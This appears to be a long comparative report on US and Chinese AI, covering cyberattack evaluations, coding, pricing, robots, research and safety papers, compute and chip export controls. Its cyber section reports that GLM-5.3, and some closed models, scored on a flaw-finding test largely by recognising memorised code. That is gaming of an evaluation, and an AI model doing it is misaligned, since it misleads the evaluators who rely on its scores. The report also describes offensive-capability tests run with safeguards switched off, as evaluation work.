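| ExploitBench, tasks solved at the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, but it scored less than half as much as the American models on ExploitBench. At the highest level, K3 solved none of the 41 tasks, while the American models averaged 49%. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, since even a model that could solve 7% of such tasks would fail all 41 only about one time in 20.

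The result on the simulated network is harder to interpret. TechInformed points out that the later of the 32 steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 therefore probably means completing less than half of the work. But K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished them in six and seven out of ten.

The agencies called the results preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models were not named, which makes it hard to convert the difference in scores into months. UK AISI also said that it had not tuned its set-up to the open-weight models in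 its earlier study, so it had probably underestimated them slightly.

The agencies switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The public uses these models with the safeguards on, while K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive work in the tests. The gap in how much help an ordinary user could get is therefore smaller than the gap in capability, and K3 may be the more useful model for some requests.

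The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is weaker in cybersecurity than on general benchmarks. Whether it does depends on how much Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn tests

Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3, which kept the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved only the post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to do particular kinds of work. According to Z.ai, the model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected, and its results on benchmarks like ExploitBench more than doubled. If that is right, a developer can close much of a gap in one field within two months without training a new base model.

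Barry estimated GLM-5.3's lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, while NIST estimated about four, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic reported a closer result on one kind of task, in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, concluded that Americans can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. The Anthropic result supports that conclusion for the task it measured, but results on longer tasks support it less. Irregular, an AI security company, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten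 in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but that difference is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Irregular also found a problem that affects tests of both countries' models. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted change by comparing the two versions, which doesn't require skill at finding flaws. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear which country's scores this inflates more.

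The Israeli company A Security avoided this problem by creating new applications for its test in November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93% of the planted flaws in every run, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, though only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once over three runs.

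Each application had 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 flaws and 86% is 12, a difference too small to establish a ranking. The test also included no Anthropic models, and every model worked inside A Security's own system of agents, which may have supplied some of the planning that is difficult for Chinese models. The test still suggests that Chinese models can match some strong American ones when the work is divided into small pieces.

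### Coding and factual accuracy

Chinese models have done best in programming when people judge the results by eye. In July, Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard, which is based on users' votes. Voting works well for front-end work, meaning the parts of a website or app that people see and click, because users can tell whether a page looks good and its buttons work. It is less useful for judging whether the code behind the page is secure or will still work after years of changes, since users can't easily see that.

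On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GPT-5.5 scored far above V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Those two Chinese models are older than K3, so part of the contrast may come from their age. But the tests also involve different tasks, and a company choosing a model to build a web page would learn little from PortBench.

Factual accuracy appears to be a weakness of Chinese models, judging by their results on Artificial Analysis's revised index. On political subjects, CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Those figures are more than a year old and come from one set of politically sensitive questions, so they are weak evidence about accuracy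 in other fields, such as medicine or engineering.

### Price

A model with a low price per token (the small chunk of text that developers charge for) can still cost more to use than another model, because it may need more tokens or several attempts to finish the same job. In 2025 CAISI found that OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance, although DeepSeek's list prices were low.

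By spring 2026 the comparison had reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of CAISI's seven tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Later results from UK AISI and A Security show how much the saving depends on the model:

| What the tester measured | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: cost per task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
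| UK AISI: cost per task that both models always solved | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 |
| A Security: cost per confirmed flaw | Gemini 3.8 Flash, $9.54 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $0.81 |
| A Security: cost per confirmed flaw | Gemini 3.8 Flash, $9.54 | GLM-5.3, $10.49 |

DeepSeek's cost advantage is about 45 to 1 in the second row, while GLM-5.3 was slightly more expensive than Google's model. UK AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and A Security counted only part of the cost of a full scan. CAISI's comparison with a small American model is the fairest for a buyer, since a company with an easy task wouldn't normally pay for a flagship model.

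It is also unclear how much of the price difference comes from efficiency. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes Chinese prices up to 17 times lower on the marketplace OpenRouter partly to efficient computing and model compression, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report. The House Homeland Security Committee emphasises subsidised computing power and state investors who help developers bear heavy losses. The Committee wants Congress to act against Chinese models, but both explanations could be true. If subsidies matter most, prices could rise when the support ends.

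### Robots

China's lead is clearest in physical automation. China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, up from 51% in 2023, according to *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, CIW's newsletter summary of Stanford's 2026 index. American installations fell in 2024.

Chinese companies are also making more humanoid robots than American companies. AgiBot has built about 10,000, and Unitree sells one model from $4,900. American humanoid projects are mostly pilots. In the best-documented one, Figure AI's robot spent 11 months on a BMW production line in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

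These numbers are better evidence of manufacturing strength than of AI capability. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements and need no advanced AI. About 100 of AgiBot's humanoids work up to 17 hours a day, but people operate them remotely. Large fleets could still help China later, because developers need data from real machines to train models that control robots.

### Use and revenue

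Businesses in China and Europe increased their use of generative AI faster than those elsewhere in 2025, according to CIW. Chinese models have also spread in the United States. The developer of Cursor, an American coding assistant, built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. Congressional investigators, who requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, found that American companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

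Nobody has a reliable count of this use. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products, and none of that appears in the developer's figures. Download totals can instead overstate use, since many people download a model and never use it seriously.

Popularity alone does not earn the developer of an open-weight model much money, because users can run the model without paying the developer and cloud companies can sell access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for every use of their closed models. Chinese developers are now trying to earn more from large users. The House committees report that some new licences require big commercial customers to negotiate separate agreements. Chinese developers may also be able to wait longer for profits than private funding figures suggest, since Chinese government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into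 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

### Can wide use make up for weaker models?

The case for China's approach is that most work doesn't need the best model. Once a model can handle a company's invoices or customer questions, a better one adds little, while a cheaper one saves money with every use. Low prices also allow more attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success, close to a single attempt by a model that succeeds 70% of the time. This works when failures are harmless and someone can check the answers.

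Skilled users can get a great deal out of an open model too. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, Metz describes how Tenzai, a cybersecurity company, used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of real organisations. Tenzai's own engineering presumably contributed to the win, but that is part of the case for open models, because open weights let a company adapt a model to its own methods.

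The case for the American approach is that a weaker model can't do some tasks, however cheap it is. UK AISI could have run V4 Pro about 70 times on its simulated network for the price of one run with Opus 4.6, but V4 Pro stalled early, so the extra runs would have been of little use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that he keeps wanting models to be cheaper and faster, but that being smarter still seems to matter most. He would be expected to think so, because OpenAI sells the most capable models it can. Better models may also speed up the research that produces their successors. Chinese developers say their models already do this too, so it would favour the United States only if the more capable models speed up research more.

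The House committees fear that wide use will give China a different advantage, because companies that build on Chinese models will come to depend on them, as American telecoms companies came to depend on Huawei's equipment. Replacing a model can take months. But a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer or the Chinese government wants to cut off access, which UK AISI lists as one of the benefits of open weights. A company that depends on such a model still risks losing access to later versions, and this matters more the faster models improve.

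On present evidence, wide use can make up for weaker models in routine work, where V4 Pro and its successors are already good enough and much cheaper. It makes up for much less in fields such as cybersecurity, where defenders who get a new ability first have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can use an open model with the same ability.

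## Who produces the research, and how much of it concerns safety?

Chinese institutions publish more AI papers than American ones, and China grants far more AI patents. American institutions still produce more notable models and slightly more of the most-cited papers. In 2025, Chinese authors appeared to overtake American ones in safety-related research at the leading conferences, but the change was so abrupt that it needs checking.

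### Papers, patents and models

Different ways of counting research give weight to different things. The figures below come from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly index.

| Measure | United States | China | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | Volume |
| Share of citations, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | Work that other researchers use |
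| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | A few very influential papers |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | Inventions that someone wants to own |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% | Inventions that later patents refer to |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | Finished systems that attract attention |

The first row covers only publications in English, so it misses research that Chinese authors publish in Chinese. A bigger problem is that OpenAlex, the catalogue behind it, lists no country for 39% of the papers from 2024. If those papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest, China's share rises to about 29% and the American share to 12%. The American share fell by three percentage points in 2024, but the proportion of papers with no country listed jumped in the same year, which may explain some of the fall.

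Dividing a country's share of citations by its share of papers roughly shows how often researchers cite its typical paper. This ratio is 1.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China, where 1 is the average for all papers. American papers therefore receive about one and a half times as many citations each, but China leads in total citations because it publishes many more papers.

The list of the 100 most-cited papers shows the clearest convergence. In 2021, 64 of them had an American author and 33 had a Chinese one. By 2024, the gap had narrowed from 31 papers to five. Between 2021 and 2023, nearly all of the change came from the American count, which fell to 50 while the Chinese count rose by one. The Chinese count then jumped to 41 in 2024, but that year's figures are the most likely to change because recent papers are still gaining citations.

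China may already be ahead of the United States on this measure if Hong Kong is included. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers, and counts a paper with authors in both places once for each. Mainland China and Hong Kong together therefore had between 41 and 56 of the top 100 papers, and their total was higher than the American one if at least six of Hong Kong's papers had no mainland author.

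Patents have moved much further in China's favour. The US share of new AI patents peaked at 43% in 2015, and China's share was under 20% about a decade ago. In these figures, however, Stanford HAI assigns each patent to the country whose office first granted it, so an American company's invention counts as Chinese if China's office granted the patent first.

American AI patents are cited more often than Chinese ones. Stanford HAI estimates that 19% of American AI patents remain uncited ten years after publication, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. This comparison is fairer than the citation shares in the table, which favour the United States because its patents are older on average and have had more time to collect citations. But applicants mostly cite patents from their own country, and citation customs differ between countries. If American applicants list more earlier patents than Chinese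 applicants do, American patents will collect more citations even if they are no better.

Patents can also show whether two countries are inventing similar things. Stanford HAI sorts each country's AI patents into technical classes and measures the overlap between two portfolios as

overlap = Σ min(*aₖ*, *cₖ*)

where *aₖ* and *cₖ* are the shares of each country's patents that fall in class *k*. Suppose one country has half its patents in image recognition and half in speech, while another has 80% in image recognition and 20% in speech. The overlap is 50% + 20%, or 70%.

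India's patent portfolio overlaps by close to 80% with both the American and the Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI. The American and Chinese portfolios each differ from India's by about 20%, so they can differ from each other by at most about 40% and must overlap by at least about 60%. The two countries are therefore working on broadly similar technology. Because the measure pools patents from 2010 to 2024, it can't show whether they are becoming more similar.

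Stanford HAI takes its count of notable models from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. Epoch includes a model for reasons such as state-of-the-art results, historical importance or a high number of citations. The count depends partly on judgement, and it changes as Epoch adds models. Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, though the ratio is about 1.7 to 1 in both versions.

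The revisions matter more for the trend. China's total of 30 for 2025 is double the 15 that Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) first gave for 2024, mostly because of additions to the list. The newer chapter reports that releases fell in every major region in 2025, so China's revised total for 2024 must have been above 30, more than twice the number first published.

### Researchers and joint papers

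All these counts assign papers to countries by where authors work, not where they come from. A paper by a Chinese-born scientist at Stanford counts toward the American total, and if she takes a job in Beijing, her next paper counts toward China's. China's share could rise simply because more of its researchers stay at home or return.

The data on researchers are much weaker than the data on papers. Stanford HAI's ranking of countries by AI talent omits China, because Zeki, the company that supplied the data, identifies only people outside China. From this ranking, Stanford HAI concludes that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, with about 220,500 leading authors and inventors in 2025, more than four times as many as India in second place.

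Zeki's figures are more useful for movement into the United States. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These figures imply that arrivals were still more than half their 2017 level a year earlier, then dropped to about a tenth of it. Arrivals still exceed departures, but the difference shrank by 92% between 2022 and 2025.

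Some of the latest drop may disappear as people update their online profiles. Zeki uses public career data and, according to Stanford HAI, assumes that anyone with an out-of-date profile still lives in the last country listed, so it is most likely to miss recent moves. Even if the drop is real, it covers arrivals from all countries, so it doesn't show that Chinese graduates in particular are staying away. Testing that would require following the same people from their first degree to their current job, including those who never left China.

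Joint papers raise a similar difficulty because Stanford HAI credits a paper once to each country where one of its authors works. The ten countries it shows had a total of 144 credits for the 100 most-cited papers in 2021, 119 in 2023 and 155 in 2024. International collaboration is therefore common in the most-cited research and has not steadily declined.

The national totals don't measure how often American and Chinese researchers write papers together. The American and Chinese totals for 2024 add up to 87, so the two countries could have shared anywhere from none to 41 of those papers. The totals for 2021 add up to 97 and leave the same uncertainty. Measuring a trend in US–Chinese collaboration would require a yearly count of papers with at least one author in each country.

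### What counts as safety research?

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) counted 1,521 responsible-AI papers at six leading conferences in 2025, up 19% from 2024. Of these, 812 had authors in China and 394 in the United States. Four of the conferences (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) cover AI in general, while AIES and FAccT specialise in its ethics and social effects.

"Responsible AI" is a much wider category than the safety of frontier models. It covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. Stanford HAI searched for keywords such as "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and "safety", but also "anonymity", "unfairness", "causality" and "fraud detection". Papers on hiding patients' identities in hospital data or on bias in lending could therefore qualify. Staff checked the most ambiguous keywords by hand, and a language model checked the remaining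 papers using their titles and abstracts.

Security and safety is the largest of the four subjects, with 641 papers, or 42% of the total. But this group includes a lot of work with no direct connection to frontier models, such as research on altered images that fool a classifier.

The number of responsible-AI papers has also grown largely because the field has grown. They make up about 8% of accepted papers at the four general conferences, and Stanford HAI finds that this share has been flat since 2019.

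### Did China really overtake the United States in one year?

According to Stanford HAI, the United States had more than twice as many responsible-AI papers as China in 2024, and the reverse was true in 2025. The previous edition, *Responsible AI* (2025), gave different country figures for 2024.

| Year and edition | United States | China | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, in the 2025 edition | 669 | 268 | 1,278 |
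| 2024, in the 2026 edition | 788 | 322 | 1,278 |
| 2025, in the 2026 edition | 394 | 812 | 1,521 |

Between the two editions, the American figure for 2024 rose by 18% and the Chinese figure by 20%. The total and the number of papers on each of the four subjects stayed the same, which suggests that Stanford HAI kept the same papers and changed how it assigned them to countries.

The United States is far ahead in both versions of the 2024 figures, so the revision didn't create the reversal. But it shows that the country figures can change by a fifth without any change in the research. Part of the reversal could come from Stanford HAI assigning the 2025 papers to countries differently from the 2024 ones, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

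The size of the change is another reason for caution. The 2025 edition described the distribution between countries as relatively consistent since 2019. Then, in a single year, the American share of papers fell from 62% to 26% while China's rose from 25% to 53%. If these figures are right, American authors lost half their accepted papers while the conferences accepted more on these subjects overall. The new American count is exactly half the old one, which may be a coincidence. Less collaboration between the two countries can't explain the reversal on its own, because it would have lowered both countries' totals.

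Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI papers and citations. That makes a Chinese lead plausible, but a gradual shift in research output doesn't explain why the American count halved in one year. Singapore's count rose from 39 in the 2025 edition to 112 in the 2026 edition, and Hong Kong's rose from 46 to 98. These increases are better evidence for the reversal, although the change in country figures may have affected them too.

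Chinese research on responsible AI has probably increased a lot, but the apparent collapse in American research is doubtful until another year of data or a recount confirms it.

### Frontier safety in China

Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, uses a narrower definition. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. At that pace, they would publish about 180 a year. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of the papers in the report's count.

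That is a little over half of the 322 Chinese responsible-AI papers that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, but neither count is a subset of the other. Stanford HAI's count is limited to six conferences and includes fairness and privacy, while Concordia AI looked for work on the risks of the most advanced models. The Concordia AI figure also dates from May 2024, and the field has grown quickly, so it's a poor guide to the current rate.

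The papers' subjects are easier to compare with American research. In 2024 they included unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model), the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for whether models seek power or show self-awareness. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, has since covered Chinese papers on making protein-design models safer and on measuring whether AI agents can copy themselves. Another issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, lists work on agent security and on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

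American safety researchers study most of these subjects too, though the amount of work in the two countries is hard to compare. The overlap could come from Chinese researchers reading American papers, or from both groups testing similar models and finding similar problems.

Comparing how much safety research the two countries produce would require applying Concordia AI's criteria to American papers from the same months. Stanford HAI's American total can't be used for this comparison because its 394 papers a year cover every responsible-AI subject, while Concordia AI's Chinese total of 180 a year covers only frontier safety.

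### Safety work that never becomes a paper

Companies build nearly all the leading models but write few of the most influential papers. In 2025 they produced 87 of the 95 notable models on Epoch AI's list, while universities produced one on their own. Stanford HAI found that industry wrote six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, so outside researchers often can't check how a company made its model or whether its safety claims are true.

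Much of a company's safety work would not appear in a paper even if the company were open about it. Conferences rarely accept product work such as testing a model before release, adjusting its filters or watching for misuse. A company may also have good reason to keep a result private, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help other attackers. Conversely, a university team can publish an excellent safety paper that no developer uses.

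Leaving out unpublished work probably lowers the American count more than the Chinese one. Companies write about a quarter of American AI papers but 18% of Chinese ones, and government institutions write another quarter of China's. Stanford HAI also criticises developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for disclosing little about their most resource-intensive models. But unpublished work at Alibaba or DeepSeek is just as hard to see, so the size of this bias is unknown.

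A country's lead in safety papers is weak evidence that its models are safer, but better evidence of how many people are trained to do safety work, whether they end up in universities, companies or government testing bodies.

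## How much computing power does each country have, and what do export controls change?

The United States has more than seven times as much AI computing power as China, and the leading American developers have an even larger advantage over their Chinese rivals. US export controls explain much of the difference, but Chinese companies weaken their effect by smuggling American chips and renting them in other countries. In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict the renting.

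### How many chips does China have?

China's total computing power is hard to estimate because smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presents separate estimates of China's AI computing power by two writers. Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got the equivalent of about 2.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. His colleague worked from demand, estimating that running China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other AI services would take about 431,000 H100-equivalents, and training another 128,000. If 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, meeting that demand would require a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

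The close match between the two estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. The second estimate depends heavily on the 20% figure, and the author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The author also accepts that both estimates could be wrong and still agree by chance.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* implies a third, lower figure of about 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. It estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 of these, roughly a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million that year.

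Epoch AI has also used customs records and production data to estimate where new AI chips went. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, the United States received about 72% of the computing power supplied worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, and China received less than 10%. The American share of each year's supply rose from 60–63% in 2022–24 to 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

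### Where "16 times" comes from

Many commentators give a larger ratio. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes it as the compute of the top American laboratories compared with that of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad, so it was not originally a comparison of countries. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes it even more narrowly, as an advantage in training compute.

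The compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories can be larger than the gap between the two countries because China divides its chips among many companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

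A ratio of 16 to one is therefore reasonable for estimating how far ahead the best American models should be. A ratio of seven to one is better supported for national totals, but Epoch AI's figures count chips by location, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts for neither country.

### Money, chips and electricity

The 23-to-one ratio of American to Chinese private investment in 2025, $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, exaggerates the difference in spending on compute because it mainly counts what investors put into private companies. The biggest buyers of chips are established companies that can pay from their own income. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion. That ratio,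 7.5 to one, is close to the national ratio in chips. It was barely changing, since spending was growing by about 76% a year for the American companies and more than 80% for the Chinese ones.

Even if China's state guidance funds had invested all of their estimated $184 billion in 2025 alone, China's total would still have been about $90 billion below American private investment.

Access to chips may be a bigger constraint than money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's problem is chip restrictions, not funding, according to BestHub's *Six Charts Reveal Where the US Leads and China Holds Advantages*.

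Huawei is China's leading chip designer. Its best AI chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100, launched four years ago, according to Center for a New American Security (CNAS) figures cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

Manufacturing is a large part of China's problem. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to use older equipment. CNAS estimates that only 26% of the chips SMIC makes with its 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at TSMC in Taiwan. SMIC therefore has to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones.

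Memory is an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes. CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, has begun producing a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, but only on a small scale.

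Chinese chips are harder to use than their specifications suggest because of their software. Epoch AI finds that the gap between Chinese and Western chips is shrinking in hardware specifications, but that the programming tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when they can't.

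China's clear advantage is electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Capacity is maximum output, and solar and wind farms produce much less than that on average. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs thinks the ageing American grid could hold back AI, and Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028.

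Cheap, plentiful electricity helps Huawei make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. China could power several times as many AI chips as it has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents use about 1.9 gigawatts. At that rate, 2.7 million H100-equivalents would need about 3 gigawatts. Even if Chinese systems used three times as much power for the same work, they would need about 9 gigawatts, less than 2% of the generating capacity China added in one year.

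### The controls from 2022 to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has tightened the controls several times, often because companies had found ways around the previous version. It first restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China versions of its chips with slower connections between them. In October 2023, BIS replaced its test of connection speed with one of performance density, roughly a chip's processing power for its size (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). It also extended licensing to 43 countries to prevent buyers from shipping chips through a third country.

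In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls, and applied the controls to more products made outside the United States (Covington, 2024). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and limited how much computing power many countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

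US policy on selling chips directly to China changed direction more than once. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. The US government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, which stopped sales, and then agreed in July to let them resume. In January 2026 it approved sales of the H200, which is far more powerful.

BestHub reports that the H200 decision might have let Chinese companies obtain 890,000 of the chips, more than twice China's expected domestic production for 2026. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so all 890,000 would have increased China's compute by about a third. But to protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them.

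Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. These gaming and design chips fall just below the limit in the export rules, which is less than a third of an H100's performance. A million cards would therefore equal at most about 300,000 H100s, and the cards are harder to combine for training a large model.

### Smuggling and renting

Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. One sign of this is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently, so the gap isn't proof, but its size is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

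Enforcement seems to have reduced this trade. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Renting is probably the larger channel, and until November 2026 most companies believed it was legal. The 2023 rule restricted exports to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear about whether this covered a data centre that kept the chips and sold time on them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how data centres for Chinese customers then multiplied in Southeast Asia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, as much as Meta had worldwide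 at the start of 2024.

In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train AI models on about 300 servers they had rented there. They carried the training data on hard drives in their suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months. If each server held the usual eight chips, they had rented about 2,400 chips.

Nobody knows how much computing power China rents from US cloud companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The high end is implausible because these companies have many other customers, but even the low end would be about a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese compute.

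### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

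The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts selling a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report their shipments.

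"Significant" means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number.

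What could a Chinese developer train on a cluster of that size? Chips rarely reach their maximum speed during training, so suppose they manage 40% of it:

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

Training DeepSeek-V3, the base model behind DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations. A cluster of the size Chinese developers can rent without a licence would need about 130 days to do this. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take the same cluster more than 50 years. Training Grok 4 in 130 days would take about 110,000 H100s. Chinese developers can therefore still rent enough computing power without a licence for experiments and fairly small models, but nowhere near enough to train a frontier model from scratch.

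A developer could try to rent 700 chips in each of many data centres. BIS anticipated this, so its rule counts the total number of chips across "linked data centers", which share workloads over a network. Training one large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, so a developer who spread the work over several sites would probably have to link them. Serving customers is easier to divide, because each site can run its own copy of the model. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than everyday use.

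It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on shopping sites and social media. ByteDance and Alibaba have a legitimate need for these systems, but the chips that run them can also train language models. Enforcement will depend partly on whether data centres know what their customers are running.

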